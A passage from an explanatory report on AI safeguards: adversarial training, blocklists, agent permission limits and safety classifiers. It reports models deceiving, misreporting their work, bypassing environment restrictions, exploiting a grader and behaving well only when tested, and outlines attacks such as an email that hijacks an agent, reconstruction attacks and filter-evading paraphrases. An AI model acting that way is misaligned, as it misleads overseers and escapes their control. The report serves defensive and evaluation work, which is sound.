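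Training with this formula protects only against attacks in *A*, and real attackers can use others. The developer stops adding attacks when training ends, but attackers can then experiment with the finished model for as long as it is available. Protection is imperfect even within *A*, because there are too many possible prompts to check, and a search for the worst one usually finds a weaker one.

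Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with R2D2, an influential early version of this approach. They described it in *HarmBench*, which also introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. R2D2 trains the model against a program that repeatedly edits a prompt to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The program needed 20 minutes to produce one attack, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved eight of them a little at each training step. Running the attack from scratch each time would have taken about 1,300 hours on a single chip. The whole run, including the training, took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours.

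R2D2 added two losses to ordinary training on conversations:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_{\theta}(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_{\theta}(r \mid x)$$

The first loss rises with the probability that the model gives the harmful text *t* in response to the attack prompt *x*. The loss is about 2.3 at a probability of 90% and about 0.01 at 1%, so training makes the harmful text less likely. The second loss falls as a standard refusal, *r*, becomes more likely. Every 50 steps, the researchers replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

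The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Meta's Llama 2, which were among the most robust models available at the time.

That same year, Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models in break-fix cycles that relied more on people. Both projects updated the attacks as the model improved, but human testers are slow, and R2D2 used only one kind of automated attack. Developers have since trained automated attackers that can learn new strategies.

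OpenAI trained the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, to resist agent hijacking, which OpenAI calls prompt injection. The agent can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that proposes an attack, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the attack several times. One email it planted got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent's model against them, released the new version to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it.

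OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger system in which an attacker model, GPT-Red, trains together with several defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a genuine failure. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. This training took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6.

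On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In the formula, GPT-Red makes *A* larger and searches it better. But every training scenario specifies which part of the material the attacker controls and what counts as success, so *A* has limits that a real attacker can ignore.

### The rule or the example

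The evidence suggests that training on a finding teaches the model more than that one example but less than a general rule. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that had only memorised particular prompts would probably still have failed on new ones of the same type.

GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks in test environments that OpenAI had kept out of training, failing on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, GPT-Red had also supplied the training data, so this result is limited evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker that uses different methods.

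In one comparison, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers broke it in 13%. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several turns of conversation and has limited ability to carry out attacks hidden in images. A model's success in resisting GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence that it can resist those kinds of attacks.

A better test would train a model on some kinds of attack and then try a completely different kind. HarmBench came fairly close to this. R2D2 made the model more resistant to every attack the researchers tried, including kinds not used in training. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several quite different kinds of attack, which seems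 right.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on October 7, 2026, provides more recent evidence. OpenAI had updated its safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. The results below compare GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol and come from 鲍's Chinese news article about the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
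| Safe responses on severe biological and chemical threats (score, higher is better) | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| Safe responses on dual-use biology and chemistry (score, higher is better) | 0.945 | 0.971 |
| Exploited a badly configured automatic reviewer | 0.3% | 0% |
| Got around a restriction in its environment, at maximum reasoning effort | 34% | 28% |

On severe biological and chemical threats, the gap to a perfect score fell by more than half. GPT-6 Sol also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did at every level of attacker effort tested. But its safety scores on cybersecurity were about the same, although OpenAI had updated that training data too. The two models probably differ in many other ways, so the new safety data may not explain all of the improvement. R2D2 and the filtering experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers compared otherwise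 similar models with and without the change, though those models were small.

A model might also learn to behave well only when it detects a test. The publication Transformer described GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it was behaving well just to pass. If so, better test scores could overstate the improvement for users. Tests based on realistic tasks help, but a capable enough model may recognise those too.

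### Over-refusal, regressions and delay

Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, is the most familiar side effect of safety training. Harmful and harmless requests often use the same words, and a model trained on too many refusals may learn to react to those words.

Developers can measure this and train against it. After training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, OpenAI tested it for over-refusal and general ability and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected. A model trained with R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, slightly lower than the 6.5 scored by a similar model without the training.

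Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical tokens filtered out generalised better after refusal training than the unfiltered model did. Earlier studies had found that removing more toxic language from the training data made correct refusals harder to teach, which fits the expectation that a model that knows little about a subject will be worse at recognising dangerous questions about it. It is not clear which result would hold for a subject such as computer security, where a harmless request and a dangerous one can require almost the same knowledge.

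OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most users some over-refusal, but the fix depends partly on a system outside the model to identify the high-risk users.

Old failures can also return. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says the adjustment solved only part of the problem. OpenAI had run regression tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such tests are worth repeating for every new model.

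Some side effects of training are harder to anticipate. The October system card notes that the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injections. Training against injections may have caused these false alarms, although the card treats them mainly as a problem for interpreting the test results.

Training can be quick, as R2D2's 16 hours suggest, but a commercial model is much larger, and testing it across everything its users do takes time. OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors to train each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards, over about six months, so most users received the improvements in new models. Blocklist changes and ordinary software repairs are much quicker, so a company with an urgent finding will usually want a temporary system-level fix while it retrains the model.

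### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes a developer decides not to release a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

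GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That makes these failures more serious, because someone who leaves an agent to work alone has to rely on its account of what it did.

Filters would have helped little. A false report that a task is finished contains no prohibited words, and an agent that opens an app without permission may be using a tool it needs for other work. Tool permissions can limit the damage and a monitor may catch some of the behaviour, but making the model honest requires more training or a different model.

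OpenAI had raised its standards shortly before. During preparations for GPT-6 Astra, an incident affected parts of the company's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment requirements, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* recounts. (Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developer intends and stays within the limits it was given.)

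OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the decision. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These omissions are probably less serious than what testers saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are a related problem that remained in the model OpenAI chose to release.

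I think the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was right, based on what is publicly known. A failed alignment test is easier to trust than a passed one, because a model that recognises a test would normally behave better. OpenAI could hold the model back because it hadn't yet given the weights to anyone else.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, fixes made by training come with the download, because the refusals and gaps in knowledge they produce are part of the weights. A filter is a separate program that normally runs on the provider's servers, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out, even if the developer supplied one. The provider also can't see their requests or close their accounts.

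Fixes made by training may not last, because anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it further. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo safety training. Some researchers have designed post-training methods to resist this, but O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning could consistently defeat the existing methods within several hundred steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights).

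Their filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as long as the best post-training methods. This is probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas fine-tuning an ordinary model only has to bring back an ability it already has.

A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, so the two methods work well together. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

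The developer also can't recall a published model. If testers found a serious failure in GLM-5.3, for example, the developer could train and publish a better version, but copies already downloaded would stay the same, and people who want the harmful behaviour could keep using them.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have a particularly good reason to finish red teaming before release. But tests of the finished model come too late to guide data filtering, the most durable protection, because developers must choose what to remove before pretraining. They have to base that choice on findings from earlier models and on their own predictions of what the new one will be able to do.

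## Keyword blocklists and other fixed rules

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the software around it in minutes, without changing the weights. The simplest such change is a fixed rule, which a person writes out in full and which always gives the same result for the same input. Blocklists are fixed rules about words. Companies can also write fixed rules about an agent's actions, such as a spending limit.

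### How a blocklist works

Before searching a message, the program usually normalises it, which means removing differences in spelling that don't matter to the rule. It may change capitals to lower case, replace accented letters with plain ones and reduce several spaces to one. Removing too much creates false matches. If the program deleted every space, "ask Illinois" would become "askillinois", which contains "kill".

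The program then searches for the listed terms. If it searched for each term separately, a list of 10,000 terms would require it to scan the message 10,000 times. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, finds all the terms in one scan. It first arranges the list as a tree, in which terms that begin with the same letters share a branch, and adds links from each point in the tree to other places where a match could continue.

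If the list contains "cartel" and "art" and the message contains "carton", the program follows c, a, r and t along the branch for "cartel". At the t, a link leads to the end of "art", so the program reports that match. The next letter, o, doesn't continue "cartel", so the program follows links to check whether the latest letters begin any other term, without ever having to go back in the text.

Once the tree exists, search time depends on the length of the message and the number of matches, and hardly at all on the length of the list. For one early user, a bibliographer at Bell Labs, the cost of a search fell from more than $600 to $25. Today a search takes a tiny fraction of the time a language model takes to write an answer.

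Substring matching finds a term anywhere in a message, even inside another word. It therefore catches longer forms of a word, but it also finds "art" in "carton", which the list's writer probably didn't intend. Whole-word matching prevents this by requiring a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the message on both sides of the term. Substring matching suits languages such as Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. Many filters also accept patterns, which can describe, for example, any number in the format of a payment card.

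When the program finds a match, it can block the whole message, mask the matching part, or let the message through and flag it for a person or another filter. Flagging is the mildest choice for an ambiguous word, because a mistaken match takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user.

### One listed word and eight messages

Suppose a school wants its homework chatbot to block threats of violence, and its list contains only the word "kill".

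| Message | Threat? | Whole-word matching | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm going to kill you after school | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Killing her would be easy | Yes | Missed | Blocked |
| He won't be breathing by Friday | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| Te voy a matar (Spanish for "I'm going to kill you") | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| Who did Macbeth kill first? | No | False positive | False positive |
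| How do I kill a frozen program? | No | False positive | False positive |
| What skills does a nurse need? | No | Passed | False positive |
| How does photosynthesis work? | No | Passed | Passed |

Whole-word matching produces one correct block, two false positives and three misses, and substring matching produces two correct blocks, three false positives and two misses. Neither setting can distinguish the question about Macbeth from the first threat, because both contain the same listed word and differ only in the rest of the sentence.

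The school could add "killing", "breathing" and "matar". With whole-word matching, the list would then catch all four threats and still produce only two false positives. But the new terms came from the test messages, so this result overstates how well the list would work on new ones.

Three new messages test the longer list more fairly. It blocks two harmless ones, "Can you suggest a breathing exercise for exam nerves?" and "How long does matar paneer keep in the fridge?", where *matar* is the Hindi word for peas. It misses the threat "You won't live to see the weekend". Over all eleven messages, the longer list makes four correct blocks, four false positives and one miss, while the original list makes one correct block, two false positives and four misses.

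Threats are rare in a real school, which makes that trade less attractive than it might be in this example. If one message in 1,000 is a threat, a term that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will produce about ten false positives for every threat sent, even if it catches them all.

### Exact names and emergency patches

Lists work best when the problem is a particular string, such as a leaked password, a secret project's code name or a person's name. OpenAI used this kind of fix when it expanded DALL·E 3's list of public figures, though the list had to be combined with other safeguards. Lists are also quick to change, as with the five-minute updates in Microsoft's cloud.

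Staff can read the whole blocklist and trace every block to an entry. This helps when a regulator or court asks why a product refused something. Removing an entry also restores the filter's earlier behaviour exactly, which is hard to guarantee after retraining a model.

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" made the chatbot report an error and end the conversation. Users and journalists soon found several other names with the same effect. The cause was a hard-coded filter on the model's output, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Software connected directly to OpenAI's models could use the names normally, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not in the model's weights.

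One blocked name was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed other people's misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and the first block on a name may date from then, according to Ars Technica. The filter was a reasonable emergency fix, because training a model to stop inventing facts about one person would have been harder to do in four weeks, and it would have been harder to prove that the training had worked.

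However, the filter also stopped ChatGPT from telling the truth about Hood. A name block affects everyone who shares the name, so a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Someone could perhaps have kept ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding a blocked name to it.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted the block about a week after the first reports. It didn't tell Ars Technica why the other names were blocked. Outsiders had to reconstruct the list by trial and error, though it may have been easy for OpenAI's staff to audit.

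Microsoft has blocked terms as an emergency fix for its image generator at least twice. In November 2023 it blocked certain terms after people made offensive pictures with Disney's logo, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). On March 6, 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to US regulators and the company's board that the tool made harmful images too easily, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). His complaints covered violent and sexual pictures and possible copyright violations, according to Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*.

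By March 8 the tool was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which relayed a CNBC report. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that it also refused the misspelling "pro choce". Microsoft had therefore either listed some misspellings or blocked near matches. It also began warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

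Microsoft's two-day response was fast, but it blocked "pro choice" and "pro life", the ordinary names of the two sides in the American abortion debate. Neither phrase is violent. The fault was in the pictures the generator made from them. The block stopped those pictures and presumably also stopped students from making posters for either side. The Decoder reported that the tool could still produce violent scenes of car crashes. Blocking the word "car" would not be a practical way to prevent them.

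### Whose text a list removes

False positives affect some groups more than others. The best evidence comes from C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, including Google's T5. Its creators discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms, which was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection with and without this step to see what it removed.

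The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. When the researchers read a sample of these pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay".

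They also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---:|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The model learned these varieties from the language of tweets and US census data, so the categories are rough and don't identify any individual author. Still, a sevenfold difference is too large for rough categories alone to explain. Part of the explanation is that some slurs are far less offensive when members of the group they once targeted use them among themselves, but a blocklist filters a word regardless of who uses it.

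A blocklist is also more likely to remove long texts than short ones. The C4 list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. Length alone could produce such a difference. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, the list will remove about 4% of 400-word pages and 39% of 5,000-word pages. The same arithmetic applies to a filter on a chatbot's answers, where a single listed word can block a long and useful reply.

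Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training datasets from the web, because the resulting models will work less well for people whose writing was removed. This seems right for a list used alone, but it applies less to the milder filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a classifier to keep harmless documents. Mistakes also matter more in training data than in a live product. OpenAI could take one name off its list in a week, but making up for pages missing from a model's training data requires more training.

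### Rewording and context

A blocklist can perform very well in a test and still provide little protection. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter of eight patterns taken from well-known attacks, which gave a fixed refusal whenever a request matched one of them. In the first test, six jailbreak prompts and two attempts to extract the system prompt produced 15 findings without the filter and none with it.

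Maiorano then tried a broader set of attacks and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to paraphrase each one five times, keeping its purpose but avoiding its telltale words.

| Type of attack | Blocked as first written | Blocked after paraphrasing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Attempts to extract the system prompt | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter stopped everything in the first test but missed about four-fifths of the broader set, even before any paraphrasing. That drop was larger than the one paraphrasing caused. A company that builds patterns from a tester's findings and then retests with the same findings could easily overestimate its filter in this way.

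The applications in the main test were stubs, small programs that imitate an AI product and mostly repeat the request back. Stubs are enough to measure whether a pattern matches a request, since the filter doesn't depend on the model. But they can't show whether the paraphrased attacks would have worked on a real product. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand, and some of the others may have lost their harmful purpose.

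A further test put Gemini itself behind the filter, and the block rates were the same. The paper concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. The evidence for this is weak, because the test counted a request as blocked only if it received the fixed refusal message or an error code. If Gemini refused in its own words, the test probably counted the request as not blocked.

Fixed rules can miss harmful messages that have been paraphrased, and they can also miss innocent words that become harmful in the context of a conversation. Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied the problem of context in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, which examines a gaming platform that many children use. They collected about two million public chat messages from 105,000 users in four popular games over 336 hours. Roblox masks prohibited text with hash marks, which appeared in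 4.3% of the messages.

Roblox's filter is more than a blocklist. It sometimes masks whole phrases, and the company says it uses AI to consider context. But it was much better at masking single explicit words than at catching harm that developed over several messages. In some conversations, one player asked another's age, then which other apps they used, and then suggested meeting. Together, these questions can be the start of grooming when they come from an adult stranger, but children ask each other the same things all the time, so no list could block them without making chat useless.

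A language model searched the collection for unsafe conversations, and people judged 322 of the 440 selections they checked to be unsafe. This shows that a good deal of harmful chat passes the filter, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate, because the language model had missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in a trial on labelled data. They also couldn't count the harmless messages that Roblox had masked, because the recordings show only hash marks in place of the masked text.

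Masking has its own drawback, because it shows senders which part of a message triggered the filter. Users whose messages Roblox had masked often reworded them until they got through. Kaushik and Hasan nevertheless recommend keeping fixed methods. Regularly updated slang lists and approximate matching can handle misspelt insults quickly and cheaply, perhaps better than a language model, so the slower models can be reserved for detecting grooming. The researchers also suggest more closely monitoring users whom the filter has already caught many times, since a small number of people sent much of the masked content.

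### China's keyword library

Some Chinese companies effectively have to keep a keyword list. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public in China. An appendix on assessment methods describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the provider updates at least weekly.

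The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight concern state power, national unity, terrorism, pornography and similar matters, and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination and need at least 100 each. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so providers can decide how to divide most of the keywords among the risks.

The appendix is labelled "for reference", so the figure of 10,000 is a benchmark for assessors rather than a rule in the main text. The main text requires providers to check what users type with keywords, classification models "and other means". Providers must also tell users that repeated prohibited input will lead to suspension, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. For models that run on a user's device, the provider must supply a security module that checks the output with tools such as keyword libraries and receives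 updates when the device is online.

The standard calls for classification models as well as a keyword library. The models should cover all 31 risks it lists, but the library may leave out 14 of them, including defamation, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. A list of words can't determine whether a sentence is defamatory, because that depends on whether the sentence is true.

The requirements also offer some protection against blocking too much. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal content, and answer all others. Assessors test it with at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A provider that blocked every mention of a sensitive subject would probably fail this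 part of the assessment.

The consequences for a provider that falls short are less clear. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can fully enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

### Rules about what an agent can do

A company can apply fixed rules more precisely to an agent's actions than to words. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, which might include the name of the payment tool, the recipient and the amount. Ordinary software checks the request against the rules and carries it out only if it complies.

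Besides human approval and sandboxes, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and allowlists, which permit only what is on them. An allowlist fails more safely than a blocklist. If a supplier is missing from a list of approved suppliers, the agent can't buy from it until somebody adds it, whereas a harmful phrase missing from a blocklist is let through.

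Suppose an office agent may spend up to £50 per purchase and £200 per day, at ten approved suppliers. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page might convince the model of almost anything, but the agent still can't spend more than £200 a day or buy from any other supplier. Without the daily limit, a hijacked agent could make 100 purchases of £50 each and spend £5,000.

A blocklist can't provide a bound like this, because a harmful request can be worded in endless ways and the list contains only some of them. A payment has to reach the payment tool as an amount and a recipient, whatever led the model to make it, so software can check that £60 is over a £50 limit without understanding the reason for the payment.

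The guarantee holds only if every route to the action passes through the check. An agent that can run code with open internet access and read a file containing the company's card number may be able to buy things without using the payment tool. An agent can bypass a check even without an attacker, as GPT-6 Sol did when it got around a restriction in its test environment.

The rule also has to apply to the action itself. Some products search the text of an agent's commands for dangerous ones, but this is another blocklist, and there are usually many ways to write a command with the same effect. Removing the agent's permission to delete files works however the command is written.

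Maiorano's experiment offers a little evidence on such rules. Six of the original findings involved an agent's tools being open to anyone. They persisted when the application had only the word filter or only usage limits, and disappeared in a version that also required a login for the tools. Maiorano also reports that rewording the attacks didn't weaken the usage limits. However, when requests were slow enough to stay under the rate limit, the usage limits blocked none of the original attacks and none of the paraphrases, so there was no protection to weaken. These limits can still be expected to survive rewording because they don't depend on how a request is worded.

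In the same experiment, a limit of five requests per second happened to cut off some longer attacks before they could extract sensitive information. The number of these leaks found fell from nine to zero, although nothing had repaired the underlying problem. If a company with this setup raised the limit for its heaviest users, the leaks would return.

Fixed rules can't prevent harm that an agent does within its permissions. When the Atlas agent emailed the resignation letter, it used a permitted tool and wrote to an ordinary recipient. A limit on the number of emails wouldn't have helped, but requiring human approval could have, if the user read the message before it was sent.

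People who have to approve hundreds of steps will probably start clicking without reading. It makes more sense to ask them only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and to let the rest proceed within fixed limits. The approval screen should also show the real recipient and the full text, copied from the tool request, because a summary written by the model could leave out the detail that would have made the user say no.

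## Safety classifiers: how they are built and how well they hold

A safety classifier learns from many labelled examples, so it can catch harmful requests that fixed rules miss, including paraphrases that nobody has listed. However, staff can't trace a block to one entry and delete it, as they can with a blocklist.

Text classifiers are often language models that a developer has trained further to give a score instead of an answer. How well they work depends partly on how much of the conversation they check.

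### What each kind of classifier misses

An input classifier can stop a plainly harmful request early, which saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but it has to predict how the model will respond. Attackers can scatter fragments of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking document and tell the model to reassemble them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reconstruction attack.

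An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can catch harmful text however the user asked for it. It is weaker against disguised answers. If the user has told the model to replace chemical names with food names, a classifier that checks only the answer may classify it as a recipe.

An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request that led to it. This makes both tricks harder but takes more compute, because the classifier has more to process and must be capable enough to interpret it.

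All three usually judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful project split across many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a system that looks for this pattern among business customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

### From written rules to a trained classifier

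Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write training examples from a constitution, a written set of rules about which content is allowed. They used this method because real examples of people asking for help with weapons would be slow to collect and too few. Anthropic's later classifiers use the same basic method.

The constitution lists harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. The harmless list is essential because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to block the whole subject.

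A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each. Another language model removes any accidental refusals. The resulting examples are more uniform than what real attackers write, so the researchers translate and paraphrase them, vary the system prompt, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. A separate program writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers also add harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

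Training the input classifier is fairly simple, because it sees the whole request before it decides. The output classifier has to give a score after every token, and the score should predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. The prediction that training tries to improve is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{j \le t} s_j$$

where *s*ₜ is the classifier's score after token *t*. The value of *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, training corrects each score separately, which keeps learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches the live product, in which a single score above the threshold ends the answer and lower scores afterwards can't bring it back.

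The last step is to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. In multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. They used traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, only to measure the resulting refusals.

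When the rules change, a developer can edit the constitution and run the process again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

### The prototype and its successor

The best-known results in *Constitutional Classifiers* come from two different systems. People attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours. The uncertainty range is about 3,200 to 7,400 hours, which is why the figure is usually given as "more than 3,000". The low refusal rate and low compute use were measured on a later version that people did not attack.

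To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, using a list of details a useful answer would contain. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

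None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no one succeeded on more than six questions across all their reports.

This is good evidence that classifiers can resist determined people, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. In many of the better reports, testers exploited the grader instead of the classifier, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to mention the right details. These attempts make the prototype look weaker than it was.

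One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this error, or the faulty configurations that UK AISI found in OpenAI's products.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

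| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because testers had often changed the question so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave a harmful answer. Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, but testers had written them to get past a model that already had it. The classifiers stopped most of the attacks that still worked.

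The later version used a smaller model for the classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The system blocked 95% of automated jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the product took 23.7% more computation.

Those attacks were varied, and some targeted classifiers specifically, but a fixed set of prompts doesn't test how a person would adapt after being blocked. The low refusal rate also depended on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider constitution from the red-teaming programme, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate for the narrow subject. Each new area of risk that a company adds to a classifier is likely to make it block more harmless requests.

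### Checking the request and answer together

Further testing showed that reconstruction attacks and disguised answers could defeat separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic then tried a single exchange classifier, which scores the request and then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always taking the request into account. A question scattered across the request often becomes recognisable once the model begins to reassemble it. The researchers could reuse their input classifier for this without special training.

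To compare the two designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Red teamers now had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of them, it produced answers with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's.

They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 requests to the older system and 2 in 226,000 requests to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The time it took to find the worst attacks is some further evidence that the new system is stronger. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

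The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair. Anthropic reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In this system it used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4, although a more efficient second classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3.

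### Probes inside the protected model

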